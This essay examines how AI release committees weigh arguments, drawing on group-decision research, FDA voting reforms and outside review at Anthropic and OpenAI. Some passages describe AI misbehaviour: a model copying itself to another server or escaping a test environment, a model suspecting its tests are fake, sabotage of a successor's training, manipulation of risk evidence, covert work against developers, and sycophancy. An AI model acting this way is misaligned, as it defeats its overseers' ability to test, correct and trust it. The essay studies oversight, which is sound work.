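A defender of persuasive arguments theory can say that the arguments were no longer novel, which is a good defence for the second project. The Institute had recruited its sceptics from the tournament, choosing people who still put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% after months of discussion. Anyone the standard arguments could easily persuade had probably already changed their mind. The concerned participants were researchers who had surely met the usual objections.

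That defence is weaker for the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered arguments about extinction from AI before. If so, the arguments were new to them and should have had some effect.

Familiarity with the arguments also can't explain why the gap existed. After eight weeks, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have. The sceptics knew that alignment is hard, that progress is fast and that commercial incentives discourage caution. The concerned participants knew that killing everyone is difficult and that predictions based on long chains of theory often fail. In the simple sum, people who know the same arguments and give them the same weights must reach the same total. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%, so the two groups must have weighed the arguments differently.

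Perhaps the sceptics understood the arguments and judged them weak. That would fit Vinokur and Burnstein's finding that a novel argument persuades only if it seems valid. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of the same dangers would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace these judgements to deeper assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants assumed that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

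An invented example shows how much that last difference can matter. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the probability of catastrophe at about 26%, while someone who gives each a probability of one in three would put it at 0.14%. If an argument persuades the second person to raise one step to 80%, their total rises only to 0.33%, so a large change of mind about one step barely changes their forecast of the final outcome. Several concerned participants would reject this set-up, because they thought survival required many things to go right.

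Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the tournament's results, that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they couldn't be proved wrong for decades. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The evidence favours deeper assumptions over familiarity alone as an explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the effect of those assumptions from that of a biased search for evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments made by AI optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, and also finds that they differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their moral values. However, the arguments people give on a podcast may not be the reasons they hold their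 beliefs.

Well-known safety arguments may still persuade people who haven't heard them. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might have made the other experts more worried, or experts who were already worried might have sought the arguments out.

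### A committee that has heard it all before

Some members of a release committee may have debated AI risk for years, but on the day of a decision they mostly learn how the model did in its tests, what a rival has just released and what a delay would cost. No study has followed such a committee, so its behaviour has to be inferred from the three explanations.

If the general arguments have merely become familiar, committee members should still accept them, but only new information should change the committee's position. Suppose one member brings a new, worrying test result, and another brings two new commercial reasons for release. If all three carry equal weight, the committee moves toward release, although nobody has become less worried about AI in general. Repeating the familiar reasons for caution wouldn't offset the new commercial reasons.

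If committee members know the general arguments but find them too theoretical, a good demonstration should have an unusually large effect. A sceptical executive who has heard years of warnings about AI systems escaping control might change their mind after seeing one get out of a test environment. A safety team with a week to prepare would then do better to build that demonstration than to improve its essay.

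If the third explanation is right, and people's deeper assumptions affect how they interpret evidence, there is less reason to expect demonstrations to settle disagreements. Suppose a red team reports that a model tried to copy itself to another server. One committee member starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous and thinks a dangerous model is eight times as likely to do this as a safe one, so the finding raises that probability to 67%. Another starts at 2% and thinks safe models often do this in artificial tests, so that a dangerous model is only a third more likely to do it. That member ends at 2.6%. Both accept the finding, but they disagree more than before. The results for Astra left room for this kind of dispute because the model often suspected that its test environment was fake.

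A tendency to discount long chains of reasoning could also favour the commercial case. A competitor's launch is a simple fact, whereas the argument that a failed test could lead to disaster may involve several uncertain steps. A committee of sceptics might therefore discount the safety news while giving the business news nearly its full weight. The choice of members would then affect the decision more than their discussion.

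A committee has to agree on what to do, which can be easier than agreeing on a probability. In most of the tournament's questions about dividing money or researchers among the major risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. One participant in the 2023 project saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". If a committee won't accept more than a 0.5% chance of some disaster, a member who estimates 1% and a member who estimates 25% will both vote to delay. If it will accept 5%, the first will vote to release and the second to delay.

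## Trials of structured discussion

An argument can fail to influence a committee because the member who knows it never mentions it, because nobody present has thought of it, or because the members hear it and give it the wrong weight. A remedy for one may not fix another. For example, appointing a devil's advocate won't reveal a test result that only the head of the red team has seen, and a secret ballot won't help if nobody has thought of the main danger.

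### Arguments that a member knows but doesn't mention

The simple sum from persuasive arguments theory assumes that everybody says everything they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups a task they could succeed at only if this was roughly true. Students in groups of four chose between three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

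In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each member got a different two, so the group together had all eight. In some of these groups, each member also read all four of B's good points but only one of its bad points. This is a *hidden profile*, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling information that each holds alone.

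If each point counts as 1, a member of one of these last groups initially scores A at 2 − 4 = −2 and B at 4 − 1 = +3. If the members shared all their points, A would score +4 and B would score 0, and they would all switch to A.

Although the experimenters had warned the students that others in their group might know things they didn't, only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything. Where the information favoured B, individual support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it.

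The invented committee that moved from −3 to 0 by sharing its scattered arguments for release might therefore have stayed near −3 in practice.

Much of the neglect may be chance. If $k$ members know an argument and each has probability $q$ of mentioning it, it comes up with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005) describes an experiment in which six-person groups mentioned 21% of the items that only one member knew and 70% of the items that everyone knew. With $q = 0.21$ and $k = 6$, the formula predicts 76% for the items that everyone knew. A committee can therefore neglect what its specialists know even if nobody is hiding anything or trying to fit in.

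Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The size of this gap depends on whether "eight times" compares probabilities or odds. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, the success rate for groups with divided information is 10% if it compares probabilities and 33% if it compares odds. Adding members doesn't obviously help, because larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

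One remedy is to assign *expert roles*. Before the meeting, the chair gives each member a subject, such as biology or attacks on the safeguards, and tells the whole committee who has which. During the meeting, the chair asks each expert what they know that isn't in the common report, and someone records the answers. Abele and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Stewart and Stasser in which groups with assigned experts kept more of the unshared information they had discussed in their written record. In another experiment that year, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups a murder mystery. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew who the experts were, but telling each expert privately did not have this effect.

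Expert roles work only for subjects the chair thought to assign. If the member responsible for biology also noticed something odd about the model's personality, nobody will ask about it.

Another remedy is for members to write before they talk. Each member privately records a position, the reasons for it and the best reason against it. The chair circulates the reasons without the positions, and the committee discusses them, starting with those that only one member listed. Members reveal their positions at the end.

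Van de Ven and Delbecq found in 1974 that groups whose members first wrote in silence produced more ideas than ordinary discussion groups, though more ideas don't guarantee a better decision. The evidence for having members withhold their positions at first is more direct. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that groups decide worse when members know one another's preferences. strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later* recommends sharing new information at the start of a meeting and opinions at the end. A committee that begins by reading a recommendation to deploy is starting with an opinion.

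Writing down a position may also make a member more determined to defend it. A cautious chair could ask members for the reasons on both sides before the discussion, and for their positions only afterwards.

### Arguments that nobody present has thought of

The oldest remedies for missing arguments try to produce them through organised conflict.

In *devil's advocacy*, one subgroup writes a recommendation and the assumptions behind it. A second subgroup criticizes it in writing, without having to offer an alternative. The first subgroup then revises the recommendation, and the two subgroups repeat the process until both can accept it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the second subgroup builds a rival plan on the opposite of the first one's main assumptions. If the first plan assumed that attackers will not find a way around the filters, the rival plan would assume that they will, and might offer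 the model only to customers the company has checked. The subgroups then debate which assumptions to keep and write a joint recommendation.

A 1986 laboratory experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus-seeking, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better recommendations than their members had made on average alone, but consensus groups did not.

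Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy beat relying on an expert's plan, but its results were less favourable to dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk's later summary of the research, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, credits both methods with improving group performance. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) tested middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and both methods did better than consensus. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with students and experienced managers, and found that dialectical inquiry left companies in the best long-term position. Participants were also more satisfied with it than with either alternative, contrary to the earlier results.

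The evidence on whether structured discussion causes ill feeling is mixed. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. A release committee has to meet again for the next model, so resentment could harm it more than it harms a group of students. According to the study, the benefit may also shrink when the information is more misleading, which is when a committee most needs help.

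A devil's advocate may not believe the objections they raise, and the rest of the group knows this. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared three kinds of devil's advocate with *authentic dissent*, which is disagreement from someone who holds the minority view. One kind of advocate argued for a position that the group knew they really held. Authentic dissenters led the others to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three did. Sincerity apparently isn't enough if everyone knows that the chair assigned the advocate's role.

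In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether genuine disagreement improves decisions. They gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed did significantly better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and better still when one member preferred the best one. Stasser and Titus (1985) had also expected disagreement to help but found no sign that it did, though they had only 17 disagreeing groups that reached a decision.

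If three people disagree but all favour wrong candidates, their disagreement can only help by making them examine the evidence more thoroughly, because none of them starts with the right answer. Authentic dissent can therefore bring out arguments that members already hold, as well as new ones.

To use this finding, a chair could ask members for their positions privately a few days before the meeting and, if everyone agrees, invite an employee who doesn't. But a company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, and dissent could hurt an employee's career, which isn't a risk for students assigned to a group for an afternoon.

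In a *premortem*, which needs no dissenter, the chair asks the committee to imagine that six months have passed and the release has been a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been read, then discuss what to change.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, has written that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but they only counted and classified the reasons people gave, without checking them against real outcomes. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other exercises, such as listing its disadvantages.

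Neither trial measured whether people made better decisions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a premortem could make a committee doubt a correct decision to release a model. The committee could test for this with a second exercise in which it imagines that it delayed the model and regretted it.

A newer method uses language models to represent an absent side. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a tool at a three-day student assembly on how to make a campus more sustainable. The tool transcribed each group's conversation, invented three people whom the decision might affect, and wrote what each might object to or find missing. A facilitator then led a discussion of one character's concerns. The characters often included small-business owners, and some of the students' final questions for an expert panel were about costs to small businesses.

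The 19 students agreed strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives, but found some of its questions too general. One worried that it could become a poor substitute for inviting real people. The trial had no control group, and the students had been discussing sustainability all day, so the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the conversation around it.

In a 2024 randomised experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups made decisions using a recommendation from one AI system while a language model played devil's advocate. When the advocate challenged the recommendation, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to rely on it.

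These tools could quickly give a release committee a list of objections, but a model is likely to produce objections that many people have already written down. If a company used its own model, the model might also miss the dangers its developers had missed.

### Arguments given the wrong weight

The forecasters who spent eight weeks debating AI risk could list one another's arguments by the end but still disagreed, so missing information was not their main problem. An experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, also showed that people can have all the relevant information and still not change their minds. Participants first read partial information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion in which a group had shared all the information. They had no need to ask questions or impress anyone. Yet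 those whose partial information had pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever switched to the right one, because they judged the new information by how well it fit their existing preference.

Getting more arguments into the open does not always lead to better decisions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested a procedure in which members advocated for particular options. Groups discussed more information, both what all members already knew and what only some knew, but their decisions did not improve to match.

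A simple remedy is to put every piece of information about each option in a table and ask members to look at the whole table before choosing. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who did this were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option. Sorting the items into good and bad, or old and new, made no further difference. The trial measured individual choices, so discussion might still lead a group to disregard the table.

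The *Delphi method* is designed to stop experts from giving an argument extra weight because of who made it. A coordinator privately asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator usually takes the average or median as the group's answer.

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. It was more accurate than averaging people's first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in 5 comparisons, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable to Delphi as 12 to 2 would happen less than 1% of the time, and one at least as favourable as 5 to 1 about 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi is better than ordinary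 discussion is therefore weaker, although that comparison matters more to a committee, which already holds discussions.

Many of these experiments also sent participants only a summary of the numbers, without the reasons, which matter most according to persuasive arguments theory. This encourages people to move toward the median simply because others are there. A release committee that used Delphi should circulate the reasons, but it would have trouble keeping them anonymous, since everyone would recognise an argument that only the head of the red team could have made.

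In facilitated discussion with a balanced briefing, the group stays in the same room. Everyone reads a summary of the case on each side. A trained facilitator then explains the rules, typically that people should give reasons and respect other views. The facilitator also makes sure that everyone speaks and brings the group back to points it has skipped.

Without such structure, like-minded groups often polarize. Fulay and Roy mention a study in Colorado in which liberals moved further left on three political issues after talking among themselves, and conservatives moved further right. Finnish experiments suggest this is avoidable. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä had people discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups, with a balanced briefing and trained facilitators. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only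 to one another. In a later experiment, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund compared like-minded groups with and without facilitators and rules, and found polarization only in the groups without them.

The briefing may help because everyone's starting position already reflects the objections in it. The facilitator's rules may also make it less rewarding to outdo the others. The experiments tested all the parts together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

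Companies would find it harder than the Finnish researchers did to prepare a balanced briefing. A writer can present the same safety findings as three points for a model or two against it, as the two counts of OpenAI's evidence on Astra showed. Whoever prepares the briefing therefore needs to be somewhat independent of the people who want the release.

### What happened when the FDA changed how its advisers vote

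The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some of its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. Committee members used to announce and explain their votes one after another. In August 2007, the FDA changed the procedure so that members discuss the question, vote simultaneously by pressing a button, and explain their votes only after the total appears.

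The FDA wanted to prevent *herding*, in which later voters follow earlier ones against their own judgement. Herding can be rational. Suppose approval and rejection are equally likely to be right, and each member's private judgement is right 70% of the time. If the first two members vote to approve, a third who privately favours rejection should also vote to approve, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the committee's decision depends only on the first two members' judgements.

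With 15 members, such a committee would reach the right answer about 84% of the time, assuming members follow their own judgement when the evidence is tied. If all 15 voted at once and the majority won, the committee would be right 95% of the time. The model leaves out discussion, which in a real meeting gives members much more information than the votes alone.

Herding seems to have happened at the FDA, though not on a large scale. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes, or about one vote in a committee of eleven.

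In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou studied transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. Members voted unanimously about 45% of the time before the change and 26% after it. After adjusting for differences between the committees, products and questions, Chan and Markou estimated a smaller fall, from 45% to 32%.

The discussions before the votes changed too. Chan and Markou measured how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning, and found a wider range under simultaneous voting. Quieter members spoke relatively more, and the share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Chan and Markou estimate that the broader discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity. In their view, members can stay passive before the vote if they know they will hear everyone's reasoning during it,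 but need to question one another first if they must all vote at the same moment.

A rule meant to stop members from giving too much weight to other people's votes may have worked largely by bringing out arguments that members had been keeping to themselves. However, the measure of breadth is indirect, so a meeting that wandered off the subject would also score well.

Less unanimity is useful in itself if some of the agreement was false. The FDA followed 97.4% of its advisory committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of those backed by only a majority. An executive might also treat a release committee's unanimous vote as much stronger evidence than a divided one.

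Chan and Markou also checked what happened to 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A *boxed warning* is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

| Outcome after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because of safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
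| Had its existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan as saying that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective".

That is too strong, because only 11 drugs were withdrawn in total and chance could easily explain the difference. Drugs approved later have also had less time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant, and the estimate for strengthened warnings showed a rise.

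Even the result for first warnings has another possible explanation. Judging from the table, 27 of the 70 earlier drugs (39%) already had a boxed warning when the FDA approved them, compared with 77 of the 145 later ones (53%). If the FDA was putting warnings on more of the risky drugs at approval, fewer would need one later. Better committee discussions could have caused this, but so could a more cautious agency. Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in September 2007, a month after the voting change.

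All the committees switched at once, so no group kept the old system for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest, a controversy that Urfalino and Costa (2010) discuss as background to the reform in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. Chan and Markou's main results held when they controlled for conflicts of interest and other changes in membership, and when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch. It is therefore fairly likely that the switch affected discussion and unanimity. Its effect on drug safety is much less certain.

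Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of one FDA device panel that ended in a divided vote between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted sequentially or simultaneously. Perhaps early speakers persuade the others before late speakers get a chance to. A chair could randomize the speaking order or ask the most senior person to speak last.

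That panel evidently held some simultaneous votes before 2007. If some committees were already voting this way before the FDA's switch, comparing the two periods would tend to understate the effect of simultaneous voting on how members vote.

### Would it work for executives with a deadline?

Like the experiments on group polarization, the laboratory trials mostly used students. The experimenters had also decided in advance which option was best, whereas a release committee has no predetermined answer to find. Stasser and Titus acknowledge that "best" meant only the option that the group's combined information favoured.

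The remedies could be less effective in a release committee, whose members know that the facts probably won't settle the decision. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case identified the culprit more often than groups that believed they would have to make a judgement. People may search harder for missing facts when they think the facts will settle the matter.

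Higher stakes alone don't seem to solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a hidden-profile experiment in which participants earned money for good decisions and shared the same goal. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

Abele and colleagues analyzed data on 25 groups of senior executives who were choosing a president for a division of a fictional company. Each executive spent an hour searching a database of roughly 400 items about four candidates, and the groups met the next day. The groups mentioned 12.7% of the items that all their members had read but only 3.7% of the items that one member had read, and six groups mentioned none of the latter.

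Some of this neglect was probably sensible. The executives chose what to read, and the items most of them read tended to be ones that executives in other groups also considered worth reading. After Abele and colleagues accounted for an item's general popularity, the number of group members who had read it no longer predicted whether it came up. That number did predict whether members repeated the item, and 29% of repeated items reached the group's written summary, compared with 14% of items mentioned only once.

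Executives whose reading overlapped most with their colleagues' had the most influence on the final ranking. This is discouraging for the head of a red team, whose most valuable knowledge is probably what nobody else knows. It suggests that when a member raises a finding nobody else had, someone should write it down immediately and the chair should return to it later.

Still, the groups' rankings were closer to those of outside experts than their members' initial rankings had been. Likewise, *Process gains in group decision making* found that groups improved on their members' earlier decisions but pooled too little information to do as well as they could have.

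The FDA's advisers are the closest comparison to a release committee, because they are experts who weigh incomplete evidence about a product that could harm the public. But they don't work for the product's maker or the FDA, they usually meet for a whole day, and the public can read what they said. Chan and Markou suggest that their own findings might matter more inside an organisation, where people risk more by disagreeing, but they warn that employees may vote strategically. Even when members vote by pressing a button, a chief executive who sees the individual votes can remember who opposed the launch.

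None of these trials tested executives under pressure from a rival's release date. A hurried committee will probably skip a debate between two subgroups before it skips five minutes of writing, so the time a remedy takes affects whether committees use it. The times below are rough estimates for a committee of about six people, not measurements from the trials.

| Remedy | Fault it repairs | Strength of the evidence | Time |
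|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned expert roles | Unvoiced arguments | Moderate for sharing information, from laboratory groups | 10 minutes of preparation |
| Written reasons first, positions last | Unvoiced arguments | Moderate, from laboratory groups | 20 minutes |
| Devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry | Missing arguments | Moderate, with some trials on managers | Half a day or more |
| Authentic dissent | Missing and unvoiced arguments | Moderate, from laboratory groups | Little, if a dissenter is available |
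| Premortem | Missing arguments | Weak, since trials measured reasons and confidence | 30 minutes |
| Language model arguing the absent side | Missing arguments | Weak, from a few early trials | 30 minutes |
| Complete list of the information | Wrong weights | Weak to moderate, from individual choices | 30 minutes |
| Delphi | Wrong weights | Good against simple averaging, weaker against discussion | Several days |
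| Facilitation with a balanced briefing | Wrong weights, and some missing arguments | Moderate, from experiments with citizens | A day, mostly preparation |
| Simultaneous voting | Wrong weights, and apparently unvoiced arguments | Moderate for discussion and unanimity, weak for better decisions | A few minutes |

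## Second reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can't order its staff to disagree sincerely, but it can ask people outside the team that wants a release to check the case for it. Anthropic has done this with an internal team and with METR. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company.

The influence second reviewers can have on a decision depends first on whether they raise arguments the decision-makers wouldn't otherwise hear, and whether they do so before the decision-makers have committed themselves. It also depends on whether the company can filter what the reviewers report and whether it records its reply.

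### Anthropic's current procedure

The main document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, is the *risk report*. Anthropic writes these reports itself and publishes them with some redactions. They describe what its models can do, how the models might cause a catastrophe and which protections are in place, and then assess the overall risk. They also explain why the company thinks the benefits to the world justify that risk.

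Anthropic's decisions now depend more on argument than they did under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

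Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But a missing safeguard that once would have required a pause may now be one of several considerations, including what competitors are doing. A reviewer who can challenge how the company weighs these considerations is therefore more useful than before.

Anthropic aims to get outside review of most risk reports but doesn't commit to it. It commits once its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, Anthropic warns in its policy, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That seems late to start requiring outside review, although Anthropic has already sought it several times.

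A company that picks its own reviewer could pick one likely to agree with it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's choice has needed the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The trust can also request an outside review.

Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Version 3.4 describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, which suggests that the same two people still decide.

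Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can use a separate procedure for reporting violations, which also covers retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic announced more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. These options are less obviously useful to an employee who thinks a risk report followed every rule but reached the wrong conclusion. The internal reviewers are better placed to put that kind of disagreement in writing.

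### The pilot risk report

Anthropic first tried this kind of review on Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model used inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successor. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic extended this conclusion to Claude Opus 4.1 and to future models within a specified scope.

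Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR reviewed the report over several rounds of revision. METR received the unredacted report and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This was more access than it had in any earlier evaluation. Both groups accepted the report's conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

According to Anthropic, the report's writers largely agreed with the reviews and listed some possible improvements in an appendix, but they did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, and chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report, so readers could compare the objections with the case itself. A single text that everyone had agreed to sign would probably have left out some of those objections.

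METR also received a draft of the internal team's review. The draft gave METR objections it might have missed, but it makes any agreement between the two reviews less informative. Suppose the internal team finds nine problems and METR, working separately, finds six, including three of the same ones. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, would give an estimate of 18 problems in total, of which the reviewers have found 12. If reading the draft led METR to include five of the internal team's problems among its six, the estimate would fall to about 11, of which the reviewers have found 10, and it would look as though they had found almost everything. METR could avoid this by writing its own list before reading the draft.

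None of this could have affected the release of Opus 4. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the report on August 20 and finalised it on October 26, five months after the model came out. Anthropic's policy also didn't require the report, because the company had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold.

The pilot was also an easy test of the reviewers. If the risk really was very low, strict and lenient reviewers would both have accepted the conclusion. A much better test would be a case that a strict reviewer would object to, reviewed shortly before a planned launch.

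### A second attempt with Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than that model. Ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company liked. The first such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026.

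This time the exchange with the reviewer was better documented. METR (2026) reviewed the version of February 11 and then a revised version received on March 3. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the revised version. METR would publish another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion. An outsider can therefore follow the original claim, the objection and the revision, which is rarely possible with a release committee.

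METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's reviews appeared on March 12, when customers were already using the model.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Reviewers who arrive after a model is finished have little chance to influence its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

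OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16. They cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are not reviews of particular releases.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
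| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

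Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Four months is a large improvement on the three days Apollo had to test Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

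Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An assessor who saw only the test results for the GPT-4o update could have missed the discussion of sycophancy that employees recalled having on Slack.

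OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

### What the assessors can publish

The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of one agreement. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly.

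Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the complete findings, including everything removed from the public version.

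This last provision matters most for the argument pool. Because the committee can reverse a release decision, an argument redacted from public view still reaches some people with power over the release. The choice of which models, documents and employees Transluce can access restricts the pool more than redaction does, because the committee cannot weigh a problem that Transluce had no opportunity to find.

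Apollo's agreement adds a rule about conversations. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

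The right to disclose a refusal partly solves the problem of selective disclosure, because readers of Apollo's reports could at least learn that OpenAI had withheld something. They would still have to guess why, since a company can have good security reasons to refuse.

Under the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but the public may then hear about a problem only when it hears about the fix, as release committees often do.

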